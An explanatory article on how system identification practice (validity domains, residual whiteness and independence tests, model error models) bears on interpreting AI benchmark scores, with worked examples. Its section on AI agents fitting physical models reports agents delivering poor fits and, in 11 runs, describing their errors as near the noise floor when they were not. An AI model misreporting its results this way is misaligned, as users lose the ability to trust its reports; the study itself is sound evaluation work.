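# Validity domains and residual checks in reports of AI evaluation results

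## What an evaluation score claims and where the claim stops

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system, which includes the AI itself, its prompt, its tools and its settings. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks (the items) with a rule for marking the answers. Evaluators run the system on every item, mark the answers and publish the average. Developers quote these averages when they release a product, and buyers use them to choose one. Legislators also rely on benchmarks. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to them as indicators of systemic risk.

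Most people who read an average test score want to predict how the system will behave on other days, with other users and on other tasks. Engineers have long faced a similar problem in system identification, which builds mathematical models of machines and processes from measurements of their inputs and outputs. They report how closely a model matches the measurements, but they also study the remaining errors and state the range over which they trust the model.

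Engineers' use of validity domains and residual checks is well documented. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, date the subject to the late 1950s, and textbooks, university courses and software manuals teach much the same checks. Applications to AI behaviour are recent and scattered. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, survey the links between control engineering and language models, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents methods from the century-old study of dynamical systems to language model researchers. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) applies a standard check for leftover patterns over time to data generated by language models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the errors that remain after a statistical fit to find texts that human or AI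 graders rate unstably. *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* (2026) draws on the same engineering literature to study when an observer can tell two text-generating processes apart. AI evaluators have borrowed more from psychology, including the idea of validity, but research that explicitly assesses benchmark validity remains limited, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026).

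### Three claims from one number

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, begins with an AI system that answered 430 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 86%. People draw three claims from a score like this, and each needs its own evidence.

The narrowest claim is that the system got 430 of these 500 questions right with this prompt, these settings and this marking rule. It describes only what happened in this test, and poor marking can still make it wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) covers five widely used set-ups for testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) and reports that nobody has assessed the marking step of any of them in a form its method can quantify. The paper concludes that a score of 82% on one of these benchmarks does not show that the agent has 82% of the intended capability.

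A wider claim is that the system would again get about 86% right if the evaluators wrote another 500 questions in the same way. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists sufficient conditions for this inference: the system is independent of the test items (for instance, nobody trained it on them), the items are independent draws from one fixed source, and there are enough of them. Under these conditions, the 95% interval from sampling error is roughly 83% to 89% for a score of 430 out of 500.

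A model's score can drop even on new test data collected in the same way. Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original recipe. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that image classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking stayed the same. Recht's group attributed the drop to subtle differences between the two sets of pictures. Years of tuning to the old test set would not explain it, because the drop was smaller for the newer and better classifiers.

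Buyers usually want a score to support the claim that the system will do about as well for real people with real work. As Stanford AIMS Lab stresses, a larger pool of items sharpens the estimate of performance on the benchmark's own kind of question, but does not show whether that kind of question resembles the work. Its chapter gives the example of a medical system that scores 95% on textbook questions and then meets clinical ones, which are noisier and more ambiguous. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) imagines a claim to the "fewest instances" of bias and hallucination in clinical patient care, based on tests that dealt overwhelmingly with electronic medical records. Both cases are hypothetical, but the ImageNet drop was measured, and it followed a much smaller change than the step from textbook to clinic.

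### Validity as a property of an interpretation

Psychologists call the support for such claims validity. Following the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, Salaudeen and colleagues define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. By this definition, a benchmark can be valid only for a particular interpretation and use. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

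One framework sorts claims by what they are about. Some are about criteria, which an evaluator can observe directly, such as accuracy on a particular exam. Others are about constructs, such as reasoning ability, which an evaluator can only infer from indicators. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs.

Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to show how the evidence needed depends on what someone claims from a high score. To claim only that an AI system answers such multiple-choice questions accurately, one must show that the items cover the three subjects fairly (content validity) and, if the setting differs from the test, that the result carries over (external validity). To claim accuracy on scientific questions in general, one must also show that GPQA results predict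 some independent standard, such as real graduate exams (criterion validity). They found no evidence that GPQA accuracy predicts future performance of that sort. To claim general reasoning, one needs evidence that GPQA measures reasoning and not stored knowledge (construct validity), and they found most of this support missing. They also check what happens when people act on the score (consequential validity), since a misread GPQA result could lead an employer to replace workers with unsuitable technology.

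The same score can be decent evidence for a narrow claim and weak evidence for a broad one, and rejecting the broad claim does not require rejecting the narrow one. The framework is useful in practice because it separates the two. Much criticism of benchmarks treats an imperfect test as worthless when it could still support a narrower claim.

Some theorists locate validity in the test itself. Denny Borsboom and colleagues hold that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. Stanford AIMS Lab adopts this causal definition and treats gathering evidence as the way to find out whether a test meets it, because different causes can produce identical scores. Suppose a coding benchmark uses items scraped from a tutorial site, and the top systems had that site in their training data. The rankings would be stable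 from run to run but would reflect memorization. The two views imply similar practice for reporting a score, which is to state the claim, list what it depends on, and limit it to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka do this with ImageNet, giving up the claim about absolute error rates on image classification in general and keeping the claim about rankings.

### Fitted models, residuals and the fit percentage

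System identification approaches the same problem through measurement. Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* gives the example of an electric immersion heater in water. The input is the voltage an engineer applies, the output is the water temperature, and noise is anything else that affects the readings, such as a draught or an imprecise thermometer. The system is dynamic because the temperature depends on what the heater did earlier. To fit a model, the engineer picks a family of equations and adjusts their parameters until the predicted temperatures are close to the measured ones. Ljung notes that any family of linear equations from voltage to temperature will fail, because heating depends on power, which is proportional to the square of the voltage.

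Estimation data are the measurements used to set a model's parameters. A close match to them proves little, since a flexible enough family of equations can follow almost anything, including noise. For Ljung, the real test is how well the model matches validation data, a new set of measurements not used in the fitting. For simple curve fitting with *d* parameters and *N* measurements, he gives the average squared error on fresh data as about (1 + *d*/*N*) / (1 − *d*/*N*) times the error on the estimation data. With ten parameters and a hundred measurements, this ratio is 1.1 / 0.9, so the expected error is about 22% larger on fresh data.

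A residual is the observed value minus the value that the fitted model predicts. *System Identification, Lecture 6* (Pelckmans, 2015) distinguishes residuals, which are calculated with the estimated parameters, from the prediction errors that would remain even with the true parameters. Engineers look closely at residuals because they contain the fitted model's mistakes as well as the pure chance that makes up those prediction errors.

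The usual fit score in this field, a single number for how closely a fitted model reproduces the data, is the fit percentage:

fit = 100 × (1 − ‖y − ŷ‖ / ‖y − ȳ‖)

Here y is the list of measured outputs, ŷ is the list of predictions and ȳ is the average of the measured outputs. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction is therefore the size of the residuals, and the bottom is the size of the variation of the measured outputs around their average.

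If four temperature readings are 20, 20, 30 and 30 °C, their average is 25 °C and each lies 5 °C from it, so the denominator is √100 = 10. If the fitted model predicts 21, 19, 29 and 31 °C, the residuals are −1, 1, 1 and −1, the numerator is √4 = 2, and the fit is 100 × (1 − 2/10) = 80%. None of the predictions is exactly right, but each is within a degree. A fit of 100% means no error, 0% means the model does no better than always predicting the average, and a negative fit means it does worse.

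An engineer on the MathWorks forum asked whether a fit of 86.47% for a pressure control loop was enough or whether he always needed more than 90%. Rajiv Singh (2013), replying in *What is the criterion of best fit in system identification toolbox?*, gave no threshold. He wrote that the percentage alone is not an absolute test of quality, because it depends on the noise and on the quality the user needs. He recommended at least checking the residuals as well, with a whiteness test for correlation with their own past values and an independence test for correlation with the inputs.

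### The validity domain

Validation data support conclusions only about the conditions under which they were collected. An engineer who has tested a water heater only between 20 and 30 °C knows little about its behaviour near 100 °C, where extra power turns water into steam instead of raising the temperature. Schoukens and Ljung therefore tell users to make validation tests cover the full domain of interest.

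The same idea applies to AI. Operating conditions are the circumstances in which people test or use an AI system: the inputs, the users, the prompt, the tools, the settings and the date. The validity domain of a result is the set of operating conditions within which evidence supports it. For the system with 430 correct answers, that domain is at first limited to questions of the same kind, put to the same version of the system in the same way. Further tests can enlarge it. Hollek and colleagues use a related idea from aerospace, the "operational envelope", which evaluators declare before testing begins. The envelope describes what evaluators intend to cover, and the validity domain may turn out smaller.

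### How the two fields correspond

| System identification | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Input signal | Prompt, including the item |
| Output signal | Scored behaviour, such as right or wrong |
| Noise | Variation between repeated runs; marking errors |
| Fitted model | Reported score, read as a prediction |
| Estimation data | The items behind the score |
| Validation data | New items, or records from actual use |
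| Residual | Observed result minus predicted result |

Reading 86% as a prediction means adopting a very crude fitted model that gives every item the same 0.86 chance of success. Each of the 430 correct answers then has a residual of 1 − 0.86 = 0.14, and each of the 70 wrong ones has a residual of −0.86. Because the prediction equals the average everywhere, the model's fit percentage on its own data is exactly 0. An 86% benchmark score is therefore a different kind of quantity from an 86% fit, which measures how well a set of predictions matches data. The benchmark score is itself the prediction here, and its match to the data still has to be measured.

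The analogy has several weak points. Prompts don't lie on a scale as voltages do, so a tester cannot try the values between two prompts. A small change in input can also cause a large change in output. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that switching from paragraphs to bullet points can alter answers substantially. Temperature can be measured directly, whereas many scores are proxies for a construct such as reasoning or safety. Unlike a heater, an AI system may have been trained on the test items. Developers can also update the system between the test and its use, so that the score describes a version that is no longer running. Finally, benchmark items usually have no order in time, so a whiteness test has no past values to compare against unless the evaluator finds another meaningful ordering.

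## Residual tests and what a fit score cannot show

A fit percentage measures how large the residuals are overall, but not whether they follow a pattern. If a fitted model describes a system correctly, the residuals are random, and nothing that happened earlier should help predict the next one. The whiteness test checks whether residuals are correlated with earlier residuals, and the independence test checks whether they are correlated with earlier inputs.

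### The whiteness test

Engineers call a sequence white when its values are uncorrelated with one another at every distance in time. Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) explain how to test for this in *Adaptive Control*, a textbook on controllers that adjust themselves. The engineer collects at least 100 residuals, subtracts their average and labels the results ε(1), ε(2) and so on up to ε(N). For each lag *i*, meaning a gap of *i* time steps, the engineer calculates

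R(i) = (1/N) × Σ ε(t) ε(t − i)

The sum runs over every t for which both residuals exist. R(0) is the average squared residual, and dividing by it gives the sample autocorrelation:

RN(i) = R(i) / R(0)

RN(0) is always 1, and the values at other lags lie between −1 and 1. For example, the four temperature residuals from the water heater are −1, 1, 1 and −1. They average zero, and R(0) is 4/4 = 1. At lag 1 the products are −1, 1 and −1, so RN(1) is −1/4 = −0.25. Four readings are far too few to draw a conclusion from this value.

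Even white residuals rarely give an RN(i) of exactly 0. In a long white sequence, RN(i) is nearly normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√N. About 99% of values fall within ±2.58/√N, which engineers draw on the plot as a confidence band. For 1,000 residuals, the band is ±0.08. Landau and colleagues use a slightly narrower band, ±2.17/√N, and white residuals fall outside it about 3% of the time at any one lag. They also suggest a fixed limit of 0.15 as a rule of thumb, because the band narrows as the sample grows and small imperfections in the fitted model can then push values outside it. Values far inside the band may mean that a simpler fitted model would do.

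A rougher test counts only how often the residuals change sign. Pelckmans notes that white residuals do so at about every second step. A white sequence of 1,000 residuals therefore has about 500 sign changes, and 95% of such sequences have between roughly 469 and 531.

When residuals fail the whiteness test, the errors persist from one reading to the next. For instance, a draught that lasts several minutes cools many readings in a row. The fitted model may describe the effect of the voltage perfectly and still fail, because it doesn't describe how draughts come and go. This failure matters more to someone forecasting the next reading, who could use the latest errors to improve the forecast, than to someone who only wants to know what the voltage does. For this reason, MathWorks' *What Is Residual Analysis?*, a help page for a widely used system identification program, makes an exception for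 output-error models, which describe the effect of the input but not the disturbance. It advises their users to pay less attention to whiteness and make sure that the residuals are independent of the input.

### The independence test

For the independence test, the engineer multiplies each residual by the input from τ steps earlier:

R_εu(τ) = (1/N) × Σ ε(t) u(t − τ)

Dividing by the standard deviations of the residuals and of the input turns this into a correlation between −1 and 1. If the input is white, the 99% band is again ±2.58/√N. If both the input and the residuals drift slowly, neighbouring products resemble each other and chance correlations grow, so the band has to widen. Before the division, its general form is ±2.58 × √(P/N), with

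P = R_u(0) R_ε(0) + 2 × Σ R_u(κ) R_ε(κ)

Here R_u and R_ε are the averages R(i) for the input and for the residuals, and the sum runs over the lags κ = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

If the correlation leaves the band at lag 3, then according to MathWorks the fitted model does not properly describe the part of the output that comes from the input three steps earlier. The mistake may be as simple as a wrong delay. Pelckmans describes a fitted model in which the input takes two samples to act when it really takes one, which leaves a correlation between the residuals and the previous input. A correlation with later inputs has a different cause, usually feedback from the output to the input, and MathWorks tells users not to count it against the fitted model.

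Landau and colleagues correlate the residuals with past predicted outputs instead of past inputs. The predictions are computed from the inputs, so an input effect that the model missed also shows up in this correlation.

### Judging many lags at once

*Residual Analysis*, an older manual page for the MathWorks program, describes plots of both tests up to lag 25, with 99% bands. It advises users not to accept a fitted model whose correlations go significantly outside the bands. The word "significantly" is necessary because, if the lags were independent, even perfectly white residuals would cross a 99% band at one or more of the 25 lags in about 22% of plots.

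The chi-square version replaces the plot with one number. For the whiteness test it is

Q = N × [RN(1)² + RN(2)² + … + RN(m)²]

When the residuals are white, Q follows the chi-square distribution with *m* degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of *m* squared, independent, standard normal values. For 25 lags, Q is below 44.3 for 99% of white sequences, and the engineer rejects the fitted model if Q is larger. Pelckmans gives a matching formula for the independence test, with a correction for any correlation between one input and the next. For a white input, the formula reduces to N times the sum of the squared correlations between residuals and past inputs. One large correlation can push the total over the limit, and so can many small ones that each stay inside their band.

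### Two systems with the same fit score

Consider two systems that respond to an input u(t), with noise e(t):

System A: y(t) = u(t) + 0.3 u(t − 1) + e(t), where e has variance 0.04

System B: y(t) = u(t) + e(t), where e has variance 0.13

The engineer draws a new input at random at every step, with variance 1, so u is white. In system A, 30% of each input carries over into the next reading. System B has no carryover but has stronger noise. The engineer fits the same model, ŷ(t) = u(t), to both.

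On system A the residual is 0.3 u(t − 1) + e(t), with variance 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. On system B the residual is e(t) alone, also with variance 0.13. The output variance is 1.13 on both systems, so the fit is 100 × (1 − √(0.13/1.13)) ≈ 66.1% for each.

| Long-run value | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of ŷ(t) = u(t) | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| Correlation of each residual with the one before | 0 | 0 |
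| Correlation of each residual with the previous input | 0.83 | 0 |
| Average output when the input stays at 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Prediction when the input stays at 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fit after adding a term for u(t − 1) | 81.2% | 66.1% |

Both systems pass the whiteness test. The leftover part of A's output, 0.3 u(t − 1), is white because the input is white. Only A fails the independence test. Its residuals have a correlation of 0.3/√0.13 = 0.83 with the previous input, about ten times the 99% band of 0.08 for 1,000 samples. That one lag adds 1,000 × 0.83², or about 692, to the chi-square total, whose limit for 25 lags is 44.3.

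These test results also depend on the test input. If neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.5, A's residuals would have a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.35, so they would fail the whiteness test as well.

When the input is held at 1, the fitted model predicts that both systems will settle at 1.0. B does, but A settles at 1.3 on average. The typical error of a single reading is still 0.36 on both systems, but on A most of it comes from the prediction being consistently 0.3 too low. Averaging 100 readings shrinks B's error to about 0.04 but leaves A's at 0.3. Using the fitted model to set a long-run level would therefore give a wrong answer for A, and this cannot be seen from the 66.1% fit score.

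A correct model can also get a low score. No fitted model can do better than 66.1% on B, because the remaining error is all noise. Adding a term for the previous input raises A's score to 81.2% but doesn't improve B's, so an engineer who required 80% would reject a correct description of B. With the input held at 1, the same description would score about 0%, because only noise would then move the output and the fitted model would predict the output's average.

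### What a pass leaves open

Passing both tests means only that these data, at these lags, gave no reason to reject the fitted model. The tests can find an error only if the inputs exposed it, which is why engineers care about excitation, meaning how widely the inputs vary.

A fitted model can also pass residual tests because it has too many parameters. Aguirre (2019), in *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification*, describes the extreme case, in which a model has as many parameters as measurements, so it matches the estimation data exactly and leaves no residuals to test. Aguirre warns that models with a less extreme excess of parameters often pass the tests too.

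Residuals usually come from one-step-ahead predictions. The fitted model receives the actual measurements up to the previous reading, so small errors have no time to build up. Suppose a disturbance shrinks by 1% per step in the real system but grows by 1% per step in the fitted model. The two differ by 2% after one step, which noise can easily hide. After 100 steps, the real disturbance has fallen to 0.37 of its starting size, and the simulated one has grown to 2.7 times it. Aguirre calls one-step predictions "close to useless" for validation and strongly prefers simulation, in which the fitted model runs on its own earlier predictions. Schoukens and Ljung calculate the fit percentage from simulated output on validation data. This score can expose slow drift that one-step residuals do not show, so both are worth reporting.

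Correlation measures only straight-line relationships. Suppose an engineer drives the water heater with random voltages, as often negative as positive. Because +10 volts warms the water as much as −10 volts, a linear model fitted to the data shows no effect of voltage, and its residuals have zero correlation with the voltage, even though the voltage causes all the heating. Correlating the residuals with the squared voltage would reveal the link, and Aguirre recommends nonlinear correlation functions for such cases.

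The standard form of the independence test also has a flaw, which Douma, Bombois and Van den Hof (2005) examined in *Validity of the Standard Cross-Correlation Test for Model Structure Validation*. The width of the band depends on the noise variance, which the test estimates from the residuals. This works if the fitted model is right. If it is wrong, the residuals also contain the model's errors, which widen the band and make those errors harder to detect. In system A the noise variance is 0.04 and the residual variance is 0.13, so the band is 1.8 times too wide. The test still detects the error in A because all of it is at one lag, but it can miss an error spread thinly over many lags.

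Douma and colleagues showed that a model can pass a residual test and still be wrong. They simulated a fourth-order system, one whose output depends on its last four outputs and inputs, and fitted a second-order model to 256 measurements. The model passed the standard test, but its 99% confidence region, which allows only for noise, did not contain the true system. They then ran the chi-square version of the test on fitted models of orders 1 to 10. When they estimated the noise from each model's own residuals, all ten passed. When they used the true noise, or a better estimate of it, orders 1 to 3 failed and the correct order, 4, was the first to pass.

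Douma and colleagues prefer to estimate the noise by applying the same input twice and subtracting one output from the other. The response to the input cancels, leaving noise with twice the variance of the noise in a single run. When engineers cannot choose the input, they can fit a deliberately oversized model and estimate the noise from its residuals. Schoukens and Ljung recommend repeating inputs for a similar reason. If the residuals exceed the noise, the fitted model has structural errors, and the user decides whether they are acceptable. Douma and colleagues do not advise abandoning the standard test, which they say works very well in many practical situations.

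### AI agents that delivered poor fits

If the noise level is known, a much simpler check is to divide the typical size of the residuals by the typical size of the noise. This ratio is about 1 for a correct fitted model. It is 1.0 for system B and 0.36/0.2 = 1.8 for system A.

*LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026) used this ratio to grade AI agents that did the fitting themselves. In each run, an agent received a written description of a device, some measurements and the noise level. It had to choose the components, write its own program to estimate their parameters, and deliver a fitted model in Modelica, an open language for describing physical systems. It also had to report the errors on every experiment. Four of the devices were simulated (a mass on a spring, a sled with friction, an electric motor with a flywheel, and a battery-driven drive train),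 and the fifth was a real switching magnet.

Frochte and Schmidt accepted a fitted model of a simulated device if the ratio was at most √2 on all the fitting and validation data. At that limit, the model's squared error equals the noise variance. They call residuals above the limit systematic, but the term refers to size here, since their grading did not test for whiteness or independence.

The evaluation included sixteen AI systems, each a language model with its coding software and settings. Seven never reached the noise level in their first three tasks and were not tested further. The other nine produced 138 graded runs on the four simulated devices, at least three per system on each device. Each run was a single attempt without feedback.

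| Outcome of the run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 85 |
| Above the limit on the data the agent had fitted | 40 |
| Above the limit only on the validation data | 6 |
| File without the fitted parameter values | 2 |
| No gradable fitted model | 5 |

Two systems, built on Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, succeeded on all four devices in every run. Across all nine systems, 40 of the 138 runs (29%) ended with a poor fit even to the data used for fitting. These runs make up three quarters of all failures, and their median ratio of residual to noise was 3.6. The count depends somewhat on the limit Frochte and Schmidt chose, but 25 of these runs would still fail if the limit were three times the noise.

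In 38 of the 40 runs, the errors that the agent itself reported were above the limit. In 23 runs, the agent mentioned residuals above the noise or a weakness in the structure in its report but delivered the fitted model anyway. In another 11, the agent described the fit as close to the noise when it was not. One of these agents reported an error of 0.858 amperes against noise of 0.5 amperes, a ratio of 1.72, and described all its errors as "at or just above the noise floor". All 40 runs came from systems that had reached the noise level on another device.

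Many of the poor fits had a common cause. The agents received the input as samples at regular intervals, and some joined the samples with straight lines, which turns a sudden step into a ramp and so delays it. No choice of parameters can make up for the delay. On the mass and sled devices, 17 of the 22 poor fits used this method, and none of the 38 accepted fits did. In eight runs on the mass, the agents got nearly the same value, about 1% too low. Their residuals were only 1.86 times the noise on the fitting data but about 12 times the noise on the validation data.

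Checking the residuals for patterns did not by itself make a run succeed. Agents did this check in 19 of those 22 poor fits and in only 16 of the 38 accepted ones. They may have checked more often when something was visibly wrong, but in the poor fits the checks did not lead them to the faulty input.

The original task stated the noise level but not how small the errors had to be. In a follow-up, Frochte and Schmidt took three combinations of system and device that had mostly failed and added the acceptance limit to the instructions. Some runs were also explicitly told to compare the errors with the limit, repair the fitted model if necessary and admit any shortfall. Of the 24 runs with a stated limit, 13 succeeded, compared with none of nine runs with the original text. All but one of the 24 compared their errors with the limit. The result shows that an explicit criterion can change what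 an agent does with residuals it has already calculated, but it does not show how much a stated limit would help in general, because these combinations had mostly failed before.

On the real magnet, the ratio was a poor measure of model quality. The noise level is not known for a device that no simple model matches in every detail, so Frochte and Schmidt set a scale of typical errors instead. Only one of 35 runs met the √2 limit on that scale, but 14 met all nine criteria on a separate list of features, such as how long the magnet takes to close. If a model mistimes a switching event by a fraction of a millisecond, the residuals are large even if the model is good enough for its purpose. The person who built the magnet also rated most of the fitted models without seeing these results, and the ratings fell as the number of missed features rose, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

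One accepted fitted model of the drive train had residuals of 1.03 times the noise in every experiment, and it passed five more experiments that no agent had seen. But the modelled drive train created energy, drawing 32.9 kilojoules from the battery over twenty seconds and delivering 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical work. In a real motor of this type, one constant links current to torque and also speed to voltage. The agent had fitted it as two separate numbers, 1.158 and 0.614. Lower values for the battery voltage, resistance and inductance compensated exactly, so the predicted current and speed stayed the same, and more measurements of them could not reveal the error. Frochte and Schmidt found it by comparing the electrical power going into the motor with the mechanical power coming out.

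## How system identification limits where a model may be used

Excitation affects the fitted model as well as the residual tests. Aguirre explains that when an engineer builds a model from data alone, any feature of the system missing from the data will most likely be missing from the model. The test inputs therefore set the outer limit of the validity domain.

### Operating point, amplitude and frequency

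The operating point is the steady condition around which the engineer varies the input. For example, an engineer might run the water heater at 100 volts and describe the effect of small voltage changes with a straight line. Heating depends on the square of the voltage. A step to 105 volts raises the square from 10,000 to 11,025, while the line gives 11,000 and misses about 2% of the change. A step to 150 volts raises it to 22,500, while the line gives 20,000 and misses 20%. Around 20 volts, the line overstates the effect of an extra volt about fivefold.

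If the input varies too slowly, the system keeps up with it and the data don't show the system's dynamics. Aguirre compares this to a driver who slows down before a speed bump to avoid exciting the car's suspension. If the input varies too fast, the system has no time to react. The test also has to be short enough that the system itself doesn't change during the test.

For a linear model, Aguirre recommends an input with small amplitudes and a wide range of frequencies. A nonlinear model needs large amplitudes, which may be unsafe to apply. If so, engineers can run several small tests around different operating points, though this makes the experiment longer. If they have only historical records, they can search them for periods when the input happened to vary enough.

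The number of frequencies in a test input limits how much the test can reveal about a linear system. A linear system turns a steady sine wave into another sine wave of the same frequency, so a test at one frequency yields two numbers, the change in amplitude and the delay. An input made of two sine waves yields four. A second-order linear model has four parameters and can match those four numbers, so this test can never falsify it, even if the real system is of tenth order and the engineer records data for a year. The model needs a disclaimer that it has not been tested at any other frequency. The slides of Ljung's 1997 conference talk, *Identification, Model Validation and Control*, list "anything outside the excited frequency range" among the things an engineer does not know.

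Ljung's talk opens with a simulated system that has two lags, with time constants of 1 second and 0.05 seconds. A first-order model, which has only one lag, fitted the data well and passed the validation tests. But when Ljung used it to design a controller meant to act at up to 10 hertz, the controlled system was unstable. The missing lag hardly matters for slow inputs, but at 10 hertz it cuts the response to about 30% of its size and delays it by a further fifth of a cycle. A controller that reacts to late information can amplify the errors it should correct.

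### Fitting a model to the errors

Ljung's remedy is a model error model, a second fitted model that describes the residuals of the first. He called it the model's "sidekick" in the 1997 talk and developed the idea in a paper for a 1999 symposium in honour of the control engineer Karl Johan Åström. The method has four steps:

1. The engineer simulates the model under test, called the nominal model, and subtracts its output from the measured output.
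2. The engineer assumes that the difference has two sources. Glad, Helmersson and colleagues (2005), in *Controllers for Amplitude Limited Model Error Models*, write it as ε(t) = g(u) + w(t), where g(u) is the part that comes from the input and w(t) is the disturbance.
3. The engineer fits a flexible, high-order model from the input to the difference. Whatever this second model explains counts as model error, and the rest counts as disturbance.
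4. The engineer plots the estimated model error against frequency, with a confidence band. If the band contains zero at every frequency, the data do not falsify the nominal model.

Suppose the nominal model multiplies the amplitude of the input by 0.80 at some frequency, and the error model adds 0.05 ± 0.10. Ignoring delays, the true factor then lies between 0.75 and 0.95. This range includes 0.80, so the data do not falsify the nominal model. If the error model adds 0.20 ± 0.10, the data falsify the nominal model at this frequency, but the user still learns that the true factor lies between 0.90 and 1.10. The engineer delivers the nominal model together with this region.

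A linear error model uses the same information as the independence test, and for system A of the previous section it would recover the missing term 0.3 u(t − 1). Unlike the test, it also gives the size of the error at each frequency, so a control engineer can check the error at the frequencies where the controller will work.

Separating model error from disturbance requires assumptions. Ljung bounds the total squared error of the nominal model by the sum of three terms. The first comes from the measured correlations between inputs and residuals. The second depends on accidental correlation between the input and the disturbance, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/N if the two are unrelated but can stay as large as the squared disturbance if they are not. The third covers effects that last longer than the lags tested, and only prior knowledge of the system can limit it.

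The width of the band depends on the input too. For a high-order linear model, the variance of the estimated response at a given frequency is approximately

variance ≈ (n/N) × (noise power / input power)

where *n* is the order of the model, *N* the number of measurements, and both powers are those at the frequency in question. With *n* = 20, *N* = 2,000 and equal powers, the variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.1. At a frequency where the input has only 1% as much power, the standard deviation is 1, which may exceed the response itself. If a feedback controller produces the input, only the part caused by outside changes, such as a new setpoint, counts as input power. A controller that merely reacts to the output can therefore run for months and yield little information.

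### The simplest model, or every error not yet ruled out

Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. In system identification it means raising the order of the model step by step and accepting the first one that the data do not falsify. Ljung argues for this under the heading "Rather Sweeping and Rather True". As the order rises, the error from missing structure shrinks and the random error from estimating more parameters grows. The first model to pass validation has close to the smallest total error, because its structural error has just fallen below its random error. In his example, which uses simulated data from a system with several resonances, models of order 2 and 4 could not describe the system, and the first unfalsified model had order 9.

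The argument against the razor is that it can lead to understated uncertainty. A low-order model has few parameters, and each affects the response at many frequencies, so low-frequency data also produce a narrow confidence band at high frequencies. That band is correct only if the assumed structure is correct. In the example with two lags, a first-order model could look precise at 10 hertz for this reason. Ljung contrasts this band with an "unprejudiced" bound, which allows for errors that the data have not ruled out and so widens wherever the input was weak.

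This bound is hard to set because the data rule out almost nothing outside the excited range, so a region that includes every remaining possibility would be infinitely wide there. Ljung accepts that there are no hard bounds without prior knowledge. The two positions are compatible in practice, because an engineer can use the simple model for predictions and a flexible error model for the uncertainty. The dispute matters most when someone reports the simple model's own confidence band as if it covered every way the model could be wrong.

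### Using a model that failed its tests

Ljung considers it "perfectly OK" to design a controller with a simple model that would fail validation, provided the engineer also has a validated one. The engineer can use the validated model to find how large the simple model's errors are and which of them the controller must withstand. The engineer can also narrow the domain. When Ljung filtered the data from the system with several resonances to keep only a band around the second peak, a lower-order model (fourth-order) passed validation, but it covered a smaller range of frequencies.

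Glad and colleagues give a precise form to such a limited promise. Their error model applies only when the input stays within a set U, for instance between −1 and 1. Within U, and in its simplest form, it bounds the residual by

size of residual ≤ α + β × size of input

where size means the root of the average square. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, an input of size 0.5 can produce a residual of size 0.2 at most. They require the controller to stay within U, so the system never receives an input for which the bound has no support. For a switch that is only ever on or off, the error model need hold only for those two inputs.

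Their example uses the crudest nominal model, in which the output equals the input. They prove that a controller built on it limits the effect of disturbances as long as β is below a threshold, which depends on how strongly the controller must suppress slow disturbances. By their formula, the threshold is 1.12 if the controller must halve these disturbances and 1.005 if it must reduce them to a tenth. The controller can therefore tolerate an error about as large as the predicted output, although the guarantee gives less weight to large deviations, which a limited input cannot fully correct.

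Whether a model passes validation can also depend on how the engineer collected the data. Gevers, Codrons and De Bruyne (1999) showed that the same model can fail on data from an open-loop experiment, in which the input does not depend on the output, and pass on data collected under feedback. They add that the uncertainty regions from feedback data are better suited to control design. A controller changes which frequencies reach the system, so feedback data can put less weight on errors that the controller suppresses. A report that calls a model validated is therefore incomplete unless it describes the experiment.

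### Tests that estimate and tests that try to break

The best input for estimating a parameter may be poor for detecting errors in the model. Schoukens and Ljung note that for a system with one lag and a known gain, a single sine wave tuned to the time constant gives the most precise estimate of that constant. If the gain is also unknown, the model has two parameters, and the sine wave supplies only two numbers, the amplitude and phase of the output. The model will then perfectly fit the data from any stable linear system whose output trails the input by less than a quarter of a cycle. An engineer who wants to find out where the model fails should use part of the experiment to test other frequencies and amplitudes, even though this makes the estimate less precise. Schoukens and Ljung recommend designs aimed purely at precision only when structural errors do not dominate.

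One review compares two experiments on the fuel system of a diesel engine, each with 60,000 samples recorded over ten minutes. One experiment used ramps and waves of rising frequency, and the other used irregular steps spread over the whole operating space. Engineers fitted a combination of local linear models to each recording and tested each result on new signals of both kinds. The model fitted to the ramps and waves made large errors on part of the step signal, most likely because its recording had no informative data from that region. The model fitted to the steps had only a minor mismatch on the other signal. The difference was much smaller with Gaussian process models, which fit a smooth surface to the data, so the error caused by poor coverage also depends on how a model fills the gaps.

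### Periodic inputs

Periodic inputs, like the repeated run that Douma and colleagues use, make it possible to measure the noise. Once the system has settled, every period is another repetition, and averaging over periods gives a less noisy response. Schoukens and Ljung recommend using about three periods, followed if possible by new signals with the same strength at each frequency but different random timing.

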